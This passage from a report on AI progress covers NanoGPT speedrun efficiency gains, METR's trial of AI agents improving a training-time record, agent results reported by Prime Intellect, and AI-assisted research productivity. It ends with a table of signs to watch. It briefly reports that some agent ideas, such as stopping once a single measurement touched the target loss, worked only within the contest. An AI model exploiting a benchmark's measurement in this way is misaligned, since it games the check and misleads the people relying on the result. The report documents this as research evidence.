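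The NanoGPT speedrun also provides direct evidence that researchers keep finding ways to train models faster at fixed scale. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR's July 2026 note on the contest reports that contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026, a 33-fold speedup.

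Many of the early gains came from importing known techniques. Between January 2025 and April 2026, when contributors had to find more ideas of their own, they reduced training time by another 57 per cent, roughly a twofold speed-up each year. No single contribution in this period saved more than 8 per cent. Each further 1 per cent reduction took about 16 hours of work throughout. Original changes took roughly eight times as much work as copied ones for each 1 per cent saved.

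These results support the view that research could continue to produce steady gains if compute stopped growing. They don't show that frontier models would improve at the same pace. NanoGPT is tiny, and the contest measures time, so entrants can also gain by using the chips better. Still, developers have widely adopted at least one of the contest's inventions, the Muon optimizer, for other models. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ training operations, and many used far less. If so, Anthropic made large gains without extremely large training runs. That also hints that research could sustain progress, though the company's compute was not fixed.

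### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems take over more research, new steps could arrive faster. These systems might mainly speed up the search for known next steps, because they can try thousands of small variations when a program can score each result. NanoGPT is a hard test of this because people have already found most of the easy improvements.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computation and experiments to improve on a training-time record set in March 2026. The two most successful, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5 and 1 per cent respectively. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

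METR compared the agents with human contributors on the same budget. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which humans would achieve as much as the agent. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so humans would have achieved more on larger budgets. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how much human work each improvement took. METR's setup for running the agents was also inefficient, and experiments accounted for most of the cost.

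The agents mostly adjusted existing settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer said that about 70 per cent of the ideas were good enough to accept, but that the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some ideas, such as stopping as soon as one measurement touched the target loss, would work only in this contest. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.5 examined its own timing records and redesigned how the program loaded data, which the maintainer considered the best of the ideas.

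Agents do better when they have a narrower problem and more attempts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents tried about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. One cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 2 per cent below the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives a later result of 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5, after almost nine days. METR's July findings may therefore already be too pessimistic about newer models. But the step counts are Prime Intellect's own figures, and a contest limited to optimizers and settings can't show whether an agent would invent a new architecture.

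Outside such contests, AI already helps researchers with much of their work. METR cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies at least a doubling of individual researchers' output. Other self-reported estimates of the productivity gain range from about twofold to fourfold. But code is only one part of research, and faster coding may leave researchers waiting longer for experiments. Todd concluded in May 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

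Evidence from later in the year is harder to interpret. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR warned that Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence before publication, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the METR staff's summary. METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes a recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a smaller increase in the annual rate, also fits well.

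AI-assisted research may have caused Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have scaled up the training used for reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, a known step spread from one company to another, and much of the acceleration would be a one-time increase in the rate of progress rather than the start of continuing acceleration. Both causes could also have contributed.

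OpenAI expects more from automation. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", Free Press Journal reports. He reasons that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that OpenAI's models recently began solving old mathematical problems in quick succession after an upgrade. If he is right, AI would produce novel ideas as well as incremental ones. So far, this is a company's prediction about its own technology. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models but attributes the 2026 acceleration only partly to automation.

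Agents working on public optimization problems have so far mostly extended known methods. This suggests steady incremental gains over the next year or two, but it is weak evidence against larger discoveries, because the models are improving quickly and companies keep their most important experiments private.

### Signs to watch

Forecasters can't tell from the index which kind of step is responsible, so they need other evidence. The possibilities in the table can occur together, and outsiders might learn of a new design at a closed company only after competitors copy it.

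| Possibility | Signs in its favour | Signs against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling | Record models use more compute, and their results match curves that developers fitted beforehand | Larger runs improve less than those curves predict | Additions to capacity still grow about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than in 2023 |
| Adoption of published ideas | A technique appears in a paper and then in several companies' models | Companies make large gains with techniques that outsiders can't find in earlier papers | Six developers released models with DeepSeek's sparse attention between late September and late November |
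| New architecture | A design needs less compute than the transformer by a factor that grows with scale, and competitors restart pretraining to use it | New designs save only a constant factor, or leading models keep their attention layers | All eleven leading open-weight models examined in September can look up individual earlier tokens, while the closed designs remain private |
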